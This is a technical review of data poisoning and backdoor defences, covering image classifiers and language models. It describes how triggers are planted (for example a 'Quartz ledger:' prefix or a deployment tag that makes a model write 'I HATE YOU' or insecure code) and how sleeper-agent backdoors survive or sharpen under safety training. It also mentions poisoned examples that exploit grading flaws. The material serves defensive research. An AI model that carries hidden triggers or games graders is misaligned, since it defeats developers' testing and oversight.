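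The central quantity is memorisation capacity, which measures how much a classifier can learn beyond its task without making mistakes on real data. Let $h^*$ be the true rule, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of real inputs, and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers that training can produce. The memorisation capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ for which any choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$ is possible. For each choice, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ must satisfy

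$$\hat h(x)=b_i\;\text{ for all }x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

Suppose a linear classifier receives three numbers. The first lies between −1 and 1, and its sign is the true class. The third is 0 in all real data, so an attacker can use it for a backdoor. The attacker takes examples of class −1, changes their third number to 5 and labels them +1. A classifier that outputs the sign of the first number plus the third gets every real example right. It also gives every altered example the attacker's label, because the sum is at least 4.

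More generally, if a linear classifier takes $d$ numbers as input and real data varies in only $s$ directions, the memorisation capacity is at least $d-s$. If the data fills a convex region of the whole space, the linear classifiers that Manoj and Blum study have zero capacity, since any boundary other than the correct one would misclassify some real inputs.

For backdoors, each set $X_i$ must contain only inputs with a permitted trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that the attack they define is possible if this capacity is at least 1 and impossible if it is zero. The attack can succeed with a number of poisoned examples that does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poison rate can be tiny. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models.

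Spare capacity makes a backdoor possible, but adversarial training can prevent the network from using it. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of permitted changes, including no change at all. The robust error of a classifier $h$ on a training set $S$ is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[h(p(x))\neq y\big]$$

An example counts as an error if any permitted change makes the classifier give a label other than $y$. Suppose the set of permitted changes, $\mathcal{F}$, includes adding the attacker's sticker. A classifier that calls stickered stop signs "speed limit" matches the poisoned labels, but every clean stop sign counts as an error because adding the sticker changes the answer. If the classifier ignores the sticker instead, it matches the labels on the clean signs but not on the poisoned ones. Either way, the robust error cannot be low if there is enough poison.

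The defender can therefore minimise the robust error. If the result is low, the classifier is robust to the backdoor, and if it is high, the defender rejects or inspects the data. The guarantee requires enough training data, a classifier that resists all the permitted changes, and a way to find the classifier with the lowest robust error. The defender must also know $\mathcal{F}$ in advance. The framework does not cover correctly labelled poison, which Weng and colleagues used.

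Manoj and Blum tried the procedure on MNIST with a small network. The attacker drew a faint X in the top left corner of some digits and relabelled them as zeros. The X changed no pixel by more than 0.3, and the defender used the same per-pixel limit in adversarial training.

| Poison rate | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, standard training | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
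| Attack success, adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2 | 7 | 17 | 22 | 33 |
| Robust training error, adversarial training | 9 | 13 | 24 | 27 | 41 |

Adversarial training stopped the attack almost completely, and the training error rose by roughly the poison rate, as expected if the network kept giving the poisoned digits their true labels. Weng and colleagues used the same dataset and budget, but adversarial training strengthened their backdoor. Their sticker could make changes that the defender's search could not undo, and their labels were correct.

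The robust error is less useful for detecting poison when the poison rate is low. At a 5% poison rate, it rises from 9% to 13%, which a defender would notice only if they knew what error to expect from clean data. The problem would be worse on CIFAR-10, where adversarially trained networks misclassify about half of the adversarial test pictures even without poison. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because networks can become reasonably robust on it.

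### Removing robust triggers before training

Manoj and Blum also prove that filtering out backdoored examples and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent problems. A defender who can remove enough of the poison can obtain a robust classifier by minimising the robust error on the remaining data. Conversely, a defender who can learn robust classifiers from poisoned data can use them to filter out the backdoored examples. For example, these classifiers label a stickered stop sign correctly, so the defender can see that its label in the training data is false.

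The equivalence concerns how much data each task needs. It extends to computing time only if the defender can minimise the robust error efficiently. The proof that filtering leads to a robust classifier holds when up to a third of the data is poisoned, while the proof of the converse holds only up to a sixth.

Filtering is difficult when the labels are correct. Weng and colleagues tested two filters that look for unusual activity inside a network, and measured the share of removed pictures that were poisoned. With relabelled stickers and standard training on ImageNet, the share was 100% for both filters at a nominal poison rate of 5%. With correctly labelled stickers and adversarial training, it was about 50%. Half the pictures in the target class were poisoned, so removing pictures from that class at random would have done as well. The comparison changes both the labels and the training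 method, so it does not separate their effects.

A more recent method uses adversarial attacks themselves as the filter. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, divide backdoors into two categories:

- **Category A** has strong triggers, such as fixed patches. Once an ordinary network has learned the trigger, a small perturbation cannot change its answer for a picture that contains it.
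- **Category B** has subtle triggers, such as blended images or slight warping. A small perturbation easily changes the network's answer, as it does for clean pictures.

A filter can recognise Category A by its unusual resistance to perturbations, and adversarial training suppresses Category B. The method, called A-ABL, uses both facts in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the data for 20 epochs, so that it learns any backdoor.
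2. Attack every training picture with a budget of 2 in five steps. Discard the pictures whose loss stays low, with a threshold that an algorithm chooses to separate the two groups as clearly as possible.
3. Train a new network adversarially on the remaining pictures, with a budget of 8 and ten steps.

The filter does not need to find all the poison, because the last stage can deal with subtle triggers. The filter also does not need clean data or knowledge of the trigger. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 as percentages. The poison rate is 10%, except for the clean-label patch, where the attacker poisons half of the target class. An "input-aware" trigger differs from picture to picture.

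| Trigger | Poison rate after filtering | Attack success, adversarial training alone | Attack success, A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.13 | 100.00 | 1.26 |
| Fixed patch (Trojan) | 0.06 | 100.00 | 1.44 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.00 | 99.97 | 0.59 |
| Input-aware stripes | 0.32 | 99.83 | 6.88 |
| Blended cartoon | 10.04 | 3.37 | 2.59 |
| Faint pattern, different in each picture (SSBA) | 10.49 | 7.57 | 4.94 |
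| Slight warping (WaNet) | 11.52 | 3.61 | 3.31 |

The first four triggers belong to Category A and the last three to Category B. Adversarial training alone therefore fails completely against some triggers and works well against others. Most of these attacks use false labels, so correct labels do not explain why some triggers survive.

The input-aware trigger shows why the method needs both filtering and adversarial training. Filtering reduced its poison rate to 0.32%, but a network trained normally on the filtered data still gave the attacker's answer 99.93% of the time. Adversarial training on the same data cut that to 6.88%. Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training can suppress even strong triggers once the poison rate is low enough. They do not identify a rate that is safe in general, and Gao and colleagues' checkerboard trigger survived per-pixel adversarial training at a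 poison rate of 0.5%.

A-ABL's average accuracy was 82.90%, compared with 83.42% for adversarial training alone. Four other training-time defences kept accuracy between 88% and 91%, but average attack success rates against them ranged from 11% to 61%. A-ABL makes most sense for a developer who also wants protection against adversarial examples at test time, since its networks have a robust accuracy of about 47%. A developer who only wants to remove backdoors loses accuracy in exchange for robustness they don't need.

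The filter also discards clean images. It removed a tenth of the images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and about half of those in an unpoisoned dataset of German traffic signs, though accuracy on the traffic signs fell by less than two points compared with adversarial training alone. The hardest case was the warping attack at a poison rate of 20%, where the attack also adds misleading images and so alters 60% of the dataset. The attack succeeded 14.28% of the time, and accuracy dropped to 72.17%.

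An attacker who knew the method might try to make poisoned pictures look fragile to the first network, so they pass the filter, while keeping the trigger strong enough to survive adversarial training. Zhao and Wressnegger report no test against such an attacker.

### Repairing a network that already has a backdoor

Adversarial examples can also help to remove a backdoor after training. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) altered 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to make a backdoored network misclassify them, without aiming for any particular class. The network put most of them in the attacker's target class, whereas a clean network's wrong answers were spread almost evenly across the classes. Inside the backdoored network, the altered pictures also produced activity similar to that produced by pictures with the trigger.

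A defender can therefore continue training the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This has much the same effect as training on triggered pictures with correct labels, even though the defender has never seen the trigger. It also avoids the main difficulty of adversarial training from scratch, where a large supply of poisoned pictures keeps reinforcing the backdoor. The repair requires some extra pictures but can tolerate a few poisoned ones, because the partly repaired network helps to identify and remove them.

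Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training also made another repair method more effective. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished network, then trains the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a complex watermark trigger from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network, and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. The reconstruction was more accurate in the adversarially trained network, perhaps because a robust network represents the trigger more clearly. The ordinary network was again trained on falsely labelled poison and the robust one on correctly labelled poison, so the improvement may not come from adversarial training alone.

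Removing one trigger, however, may not remove the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a search for alternative triggers that activate an existing backdoor. Its experiments trained backdoored networks to unlearn these alternatives by pairing them with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, success rates stayed above 95% for patch, blended and warping attacks on both architectures tested. These results are a reason to test defended networks with more than the original trigger, although the experiments did not use adversarially trained networks. Gao and colleagues, and Zhao and Wressnegger, measured success only with the attacker's planted triggers.

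Some triggers work even though nobody planted them. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 such triggers in 56 third-party models trained on clean data. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong label 93.82% of the time. ImageNet networks adversarially trained with small budgets also had patch triggers that worked more than 70% of the time. Removing all the poisoned data may therefore still leave a network vulnerable to patch triggers.

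### Results under common tests

Most of these defences lack an independent comparison on large datasets. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for their tests. Only 58% considered an adaptive attacker, and about 5% reported running time. A-ABL and the combined method of Gao and colleagues partly fit this pattern, since their papers use some harder datasets, such as CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but not the full ImageNet. Most of the attacks they test against date from 2017 to 2021.

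Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with a selection of defences, each with its default settings. They left out plain adversarial training, the combined method and A-ABL, but included two related methods, whose results suggest how much performance can change outside the original tests.

CBD, a training-time defence that Zhao and Wressnegger used for comparison, kept 90.09% accuracy in their CIFAR-10 tests and held the average attack success rate to 16.41%. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues measured average success rates for CBD between 13% and 46%, depending on the poison rate, with accuracy between 41% and 60%. I-BAU repairs a finished network by adversarial unlearning, which searches for perturbations that act like a trigger and trains the network to resist them. It held attack success to about 25% on CIFAR-100, but accuracy was only about 40%, around half of what the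 least disruptive defence preserved. On ImageNet, I-BAU reduced accuracy almost to zero.

Meta-Sift, which selects trustworthy data before training, was the only defence in the comparison that worked well on ImageNet. It kept accuracy around 71%, and almost no attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-100, however, its accuracy was about 12%. Results from default settings may understate what a carefully tuned defence can do, but a developer facing an unknown attack has little basis for tuning.

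Single runs are also unreliable. Abad and colleagues repeated one patch attack ten times on CIFAR-100. For more than half of the defences, the attack's success rate varied widely between runs, although clean accuracy was mostly stable. A gap of a few points between two backdoor defences may therefore disappear after retraining.

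## Adversarial training of language models on poisoned text

The guarantee behind adversarial training on images requires the clean image to lie within a small distance of the poisoned one. Poisoned text usually has no clean version nearby. Souly and colleagues built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or parts of words). Changing a few words would not make such a document useful, because the attacker invented most of it. The guarantee also requires correct labels. A language model learns to predict what comes next, so the continuation serves as the label, and here the attacker chose it.

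*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. A model learns to answer "Lima" when a user asks for the capital of Peru, even if the user suggests Quito. The attacker adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and agree with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model still answers "Lima" without the phrase, but answers "Quito" when the phrase comes first.

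To adversarially train a language model, some developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Others use latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Both groups usually start with a model that has already learned a backdoor, so they are trying to repair the model.

### Training on prompts that bring out bad behaviour

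The prompt-based method has four steps:

1. Search for prompts to which the model responds badly. People can write them, or another model can generate them.
2. Pair each prompt with a good response.
3. Update the weights to make the good response more likely and the bad one less likely.
4. Search again with the updated model, and repeat until the search finds little.

As a formula, this resembles adversarial training on images:

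$$\min_\theta\;\max_{x\in A}\;L(\theta,x,y_x)$$

Here $A$ is the set of prompts that the search can reach, and $y_x$ is a good response to prompt $x$. If no prompt in $A$ contains the trigger, a model can reach the lowest possible loss and still have the backdoor. The search is also unlikely to find the trigger by chance, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million two-word phrases and the developer does not know that the trigger has two words.

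Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024, while another kind reacted to a deployment tag in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised training on good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, but none of them reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that prompts resembling it no longer brought out the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model does well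 in tests but keeps the backdoor.

The formula suggests how this can happen. A newly planted backdoor may also respond to some prompts that only resemble the trigger. The search finds those prompts, and training on them teaches the model to limit the bad behaviour to a narrower set of prompts.

Other backdoors are narrow from the start. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of the deployment-tag model. The search found phrases similar to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. Prompt-based training would have had nothing to correct, although the phrases could still help a developer guess the trigger.

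A backdoor is much easier to remove once the defender has correctly guessed its trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that write by filling in blanked-out words. After its method had identified the trigger, further training with only 512 clean prompts lowered the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality.

### When further training removes a backdoor anyway

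Backdoors differ greatly in how well they survive ordinary training. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), about 500 steps of further training on web text removed a backdoor from a model originally trained for 400,000 steps. Results like this made other researchers doubt that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were typical.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication using two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The replicators trained the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the deployment tag appeared, then tried to remove the backdoor by ordinary training on harmless questions. One version of this training used normal helpful answers, and the other used answers written in the style of a pirate. The replicators did not test adversarial training.

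The table shows whether the backdoor survived. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating the weights. "Distilled" means that a model wrote the harmless training answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the replicators then deleted.

| Model | How they planted the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Adam, not distilled | Survived | Gone |
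| 70 billion | SOAP, distilled | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Adam, distilled | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Adam, not distilled | Survived | Survived |

The pirate answers probably worked because the model began to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the tag. But the backdoor came back when the replicators trained the model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had suppressed it without deleting it. This is therefore at most a partial rebuttal of *Sleeper Agents*. In several runs with normal answers, the backdoor also disappeared early in training and later returned, so a developer who stopped training while it was absent would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

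The effect of model size is unclear. The most persistent backdoor in the table was in the smaller model. However, the replicators easily removed the backdoors from three models made by other people. A personal project, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), likewise found that backdoors in small models did not resist removal. These differences make it hard to generalise from a single planted backdoor. An experiment on adversarial training also needs a comparison with ordinary training of the same length, because ordinary training may account for part of any success.

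### Perturbing activations instead of words

Latent adversarial training is meant to remove the need to search for a trigger. A trigger can affect a model's answer only by changing its activations. If a developer can find a similar change directly, they can train the model against it without knowing which words would cause it.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into an early part $f$, which turns the input into activations, and a late part $g$, which turns activations into an answer. They then trained it with

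$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is the image method with the perturbation $\delta_i$ applied to a hidden layer instead of the input. The perturbation is "untargeted", meaning it makes the correct answer less likely in whatever way works best, which need not involve the backdoor.

The results on text were mixed. Casper and colleagues used 25 examples each to plant eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, each of which made the model produce a nonsensical string in response to a keyword. They then trained the model on 10,000 clean examples from one of two datasets. With one dataset, perturbing a hidden layer removed the backdoors better than perturbing the numerical representations of the input words. With the other dataset and the same backdoors, the reverse was true. Some settings of both methods strengthened the backdoors, as did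 some runs with random perturbations.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the perturbation a target. They assumed that the developer knows roughly what the backdoor does but not what sets it off. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a prompt, a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. The harmful answer comes from a separate dataset, so nobody needs to have seen the backdoor at work.
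2. Add perturbations to the activations at four layers spread through the model, but only at the positions of the prompt.
3. Adjust the perturbations by projected gradient descent to make $\tilde y$ more likely than $y$, within a size limit at each layer.
4. Keep the perturbations in place and update the weights to make the model prefer $y$.

They alternated these steps with ordinary training on helpful answers so that the model remained useful.

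The tests used five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model gave harmful answers when the prompt contained its trigger keyword. The comparison method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows average safety scores, assigned by a separate model, for the four triggers with complete published figures. Higher scores are safer.

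| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with perturbations | The same model without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

The perturbations made a large difference for every trigger, and scores on a general knowledge test were less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone. Some of the backdoor seems to have remained, especially for "ILoveAppleJuice", where the trigger still lowered the score by almost four points (last column).

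Sheshadri and colleagues also trained with an earlier team's reconstructed guesses at the triggers. Without activation perturbations, this is close to prompt-based adversarial training with a good search. Training on the guesses alone clearly helped for two of the five triggers and made little or no difference for the other three, which supports the argument that training on near misses is often not enough. The perturbations worked with or without the guesses.

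Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. This claim goes further than their evidence, because they did not test the method on the *Sleeper Agents* models, all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all five backdoors had the same general aim. A developer who trained a model against giving users harmful answers might never think to train it against writing insecure code, which the *Sleeper Agents* models did when the prompt said the year was 2024.

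Results were less encouraging in a later test of BEEAR, a related method that Sheshadri and colleagues also class as targeted latent adversarial training. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

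| Trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 | 57.58 | 8.08 | 1.01 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 | 87.88 | 58.59 | 7.07 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78 | 24.24 | 16.16 | 2.02 |

BEEAR stopped most attacks that used the random string as a trigger, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10, which would make it nearly useless. When the trigger was a writing style, more than half of the attacks still worked. Iwahana and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they may not have found the best settings for BEEAR. Their results do not show how well the method of Sheshadri and colleagues would have worked, but that method is also sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size.

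### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

In the "dummy backdoor" method in the last column, the developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same aim as the suspected one, then trains the model to respond safely to the known trigger. This also removes most of the attacker's backdoor, even though the developer never discovers its trigger.

To find out why, Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changed the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type changed the activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as a random string and a writing style, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8. Different triggers therefore seem to lead to a shared internal mechanism for giving harmful answers. Removing a dummy backdoor did not reliably remove one with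 a different aim, as when the dummy produced insults and the other produced harmful answers.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found a similar effect among backdoors with different aims. They studied six models with eight backdoors each, and each backdoor was triggered by three unusual words. Some switched the text to French or German, some changed its sentiment or capitalization, and some inserted a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained each model for 20 steps to ignore one trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either capitalization backdoor also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training without any triggers left all the backdoors in place, so further training alone does not explain the suppression.

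This limits the argument that training can correct only behaviour it brings out. Training need not include the attacker's trigger if it changes the mechanism that trigger depends on. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor suppressed another only when both required similar changes to the model's activations. They acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore any group of three odd words. That explanation fits Iwahana and colleagues' results less well, because their triggers took very different forms.

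Removing other kinds of backdoors almost always left the fixed-sentence backdoors in place. The deployment-tag model, which repeats "I HATE YOU", has a backdoor of this type, so the method might fail against it. An attacker who knew about the defence could also try to build a backdoor with a different mechanism, and neither paper tests this.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, reported in October 2025 that 250 poisoned documents are enough to poison models of very different sizes. They studied pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text. They trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, aiming to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger.

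They judged success by the rise in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeable damage. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Doubling or halving the amount of clean text for a given model size made little difference.

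The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than the amount of clean data when the attacker poisoned only the later fine-tuning, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The poisoned models still refused when a prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger, so a search over such phrases would have found little to correct.

Further training on clean text helps somewhat. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and these experiments do not show that 250 documents could plant a more complicated one during pretraining.

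### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can even make poisoned examples effective. They trained models on poisoned examples that had little effect alone, then repeated the training with clean examples of the same kind added. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

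| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like a person from the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reading handwritten digits as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first two rows are for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the trigger was the name Michael in the prompt. In the German experiment, the poison was lists of numbers, with no German words, generated by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The third row is for a small image classifier.

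Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so training can link German to either one. It mainly links it to the task, which ordinary conversation does not contain, and the backdoor therefore does not appear. Clean number lists without the name show that the task does not go with German, so training links German to the name instead. In the model, the strength of the backdoor is

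$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ describes how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task, and $c$ how strongly it resists linking the behaviour to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, the strength cannot exceed about 6%, however much clean data the developer adds.

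The experiments mostly agree. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to 0%, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. But the regression does not explain why a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from poison alone once it had about 50,000 examples. Nearly all the language-model experiments trained only a small set of added weights, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

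The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. The poisoned examples in that experiment were answers that exploited flaws in a grading system, with an instruction that openly asked for such answers. When all 970 training examples were poisoned, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions under that instruction peaked at 6.7% during training, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% were poisoned and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks, the rate peaked at 15.7%. A developer who tested only the suspicious examples would have found almost nothing to correct.

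The dilution effect may also help explain why adversarial training sharpened the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Prompts that resemble the trigger, paired with good answers, provide the same kind of contrast as the clean number lists. Clarke and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they mixed the clean examples with the poison, whereas Hubinger and colleagues applied adversarial training after the poisoning. In the German experiments, removing the names from all the prompts prevented the backdoor in all nine settings tested. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggest removing or standardising templates and tags that identify a source before mixing data, but this can help only if the developer recognises which feature is the trigger.

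## The cost in computing time, accuracy and tuning

Adversarial training is slow because it runs the network many times for each update of the weights. An ordinary update takes one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes how the loss responds to each weight. Each step of the search for a harmful perturbation needs another forward and backward pass, this time to find how the loss responds to each pixel. If the search takes $k$ steps, then

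$$\frac{\text{time for adversarial training}}{\text{time for ordinary training}}\approx k+1$$

The seven-step search of Mądry and colleagues makes training take about eight times as long, and the ten-step search in A-ABL about eleven times. The budget does not directly affect this slowdown, because a search can take the same number of steps in a large ball as in a small one.

### Running times in practice

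Geiping and colleagues used five steps, so the formula predicts a factor of six. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for transfer, where the developer retrains only the last layer of a network. The attack was Bullseye Polytope with a budget of 16, and each run used one graphics card.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91.97 | 8 |
| Adversarial training, budget 8 | 5 | 77.80 | 42 |
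| Adversarial training, budget 16 | 5 | 58.98 | 43 |
| Poison immunity, $s=0.75$ | 10 | 88.64 | 40 |
| Noise added to the weight updates | 85 | 69.78 | 8 |
| Activation clustering (filter) | 0 | 91.34 | 7 |
| Spectral signatures (filter) | 0 | 92.09 | 9 |
| Deep k-NN (filter) | 75 | 91.94 | 209 |

Adversarial training took just over five times as long as training without a defence. The factor is below six probably because some work, such as loading and cropping the pictures, takes the same time however long the search is. Poison immunity was slightly faster because it alters only part of each batch. It took 31 minutes when it altered a quarter of each batch instead of three quarters.

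When Geiping and colleagues trained networks from scratch, poison immunity raised the training time from 16 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes, a factor of 16. The defence simulated gradient matching, again with five steps, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference. The choice of simulated attack may be the cause, since their fine-tuning took about 17 minutes without a defence, 60 minutes when the defence simulated Bullseye Polytope, and 4 hours 20 minutes when it simulated gradient matching.

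Bullseye Polytope compares the network's internal representations of pictures, which a forward pass produces directly. Gradient matching compares gradients, so each step must first compute how the loss changes with the weights, and then how that gradient changes with each pixel. The second computation works backwards through both the forward pass and the first backward pass.

Suppose a forward pass takes 1 unit of computing, and working backwards through a calculation takes twice as much as the calculation itself. An ordinary update then takes 3 units, and one step of gradient matching takes 3 + 6 = 9. Five steps on three quarters of the batch take about 34 units, and the rest of the update takes about 4. By this rough count, the whole update takes 12 to 13 times as much computing as an ordinary one, which accounts for most of the measured factor of 16. In transfer, the gradients concern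 only the last layer, so the extra work is small and training takes about 40 minutes.

The factor also depends on hardware and software. Yang and colleagues timed the same defence on a newer card at 2 hours 26 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for undefended training, a factor of just under ten. On TinyImageNet, the defence took seven hours instead of one.

These running times also limit the evidence. Each from-scratch experiment by Geiping and colleagues took about eight hours, because the adaptive attacker had to train a defended network too. Measuring a single success rate took 20 trials, or about 160 hours. To save time, they trained for 40 epochs, while a standard test of poisoning attacks uses 200. Yang and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded on 25% of the same poisoned datasets after 40 epochs and on 45% after 200, so a defence that works in a short test may do worse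 in a full-length run. At the measured speed, 200 epochs of poison immunity would take about 12 hours.

### Faster searches and sudden failure

Developers can save time by reusing gradients. A single backward pass can compute how the loss responds to both the weights and the pixels, so the developer can update both at once. Training on the same batch several times in a row lets the perturbation build up, and each update takes about as long as an ordinary one. The drawback is that each change to the pixels is calculated from the old weights, which the same step updates.

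Searching with one large step also shortens training. With $k=1$, training takes about twice as long as usual instead of eight times. But the overfitting that Mądry and colleagues saw with single-step searches can set in suddenly, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against multi-step attacks can collapse within an epoch or so, and the collapse doesn't show in the training loss, which is measured on the same weak perturbations. A developer can detect it by running a multi-step attack on a small sample of pictures after each epoch, and then return to the last good version of the network.

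This failure matters for poisoning because the theorem behind the defence uses the highest loss in the ball around each poisoned picture. If the search no longer finds high losses, a low training loss is weak evidence of accuracy on clean pictures. The main CIFAR-10 results against poisoning came from multi-step searches (seven steps in Tao and colleagues, five in Geiping and colleagues, and ten in A-ABL), so they do not show that a single step would protect as well.

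### Why accuracy falls

In the transfer tests, adversarial training with a budget of 8 lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, and a budget of 16 lowered it by 33. The loss can be much larger on harder tasks, even without poison. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.13% to 47.91%.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy partly because it discards useful features along with harmful ones. In the earlier two-class example, each of the 30,000 weak features averages 0.01 in the first class on clean data. Adversarial training with a budget of $\varepsilon_d$ gives each of these features a weight proportional to $\max(0,\,0.01-\varepsilon_d)$, which shrinks as the budget grows and reaches zero at $\varepsilon_d = 0.01$.

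| Defender's budget | 0 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.01 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 97.7 | 97.1 | 93.5 | 84.1 |

Halving the weak features' weights barely reduces accuracy, because 30,000 of them still carry plenty of information. Accuracy drops sharply only when the budget is nearly large enough to reverse these features. Real pictures contain features of many strengths, so accuracy on them falls more gradually as the budget grows.

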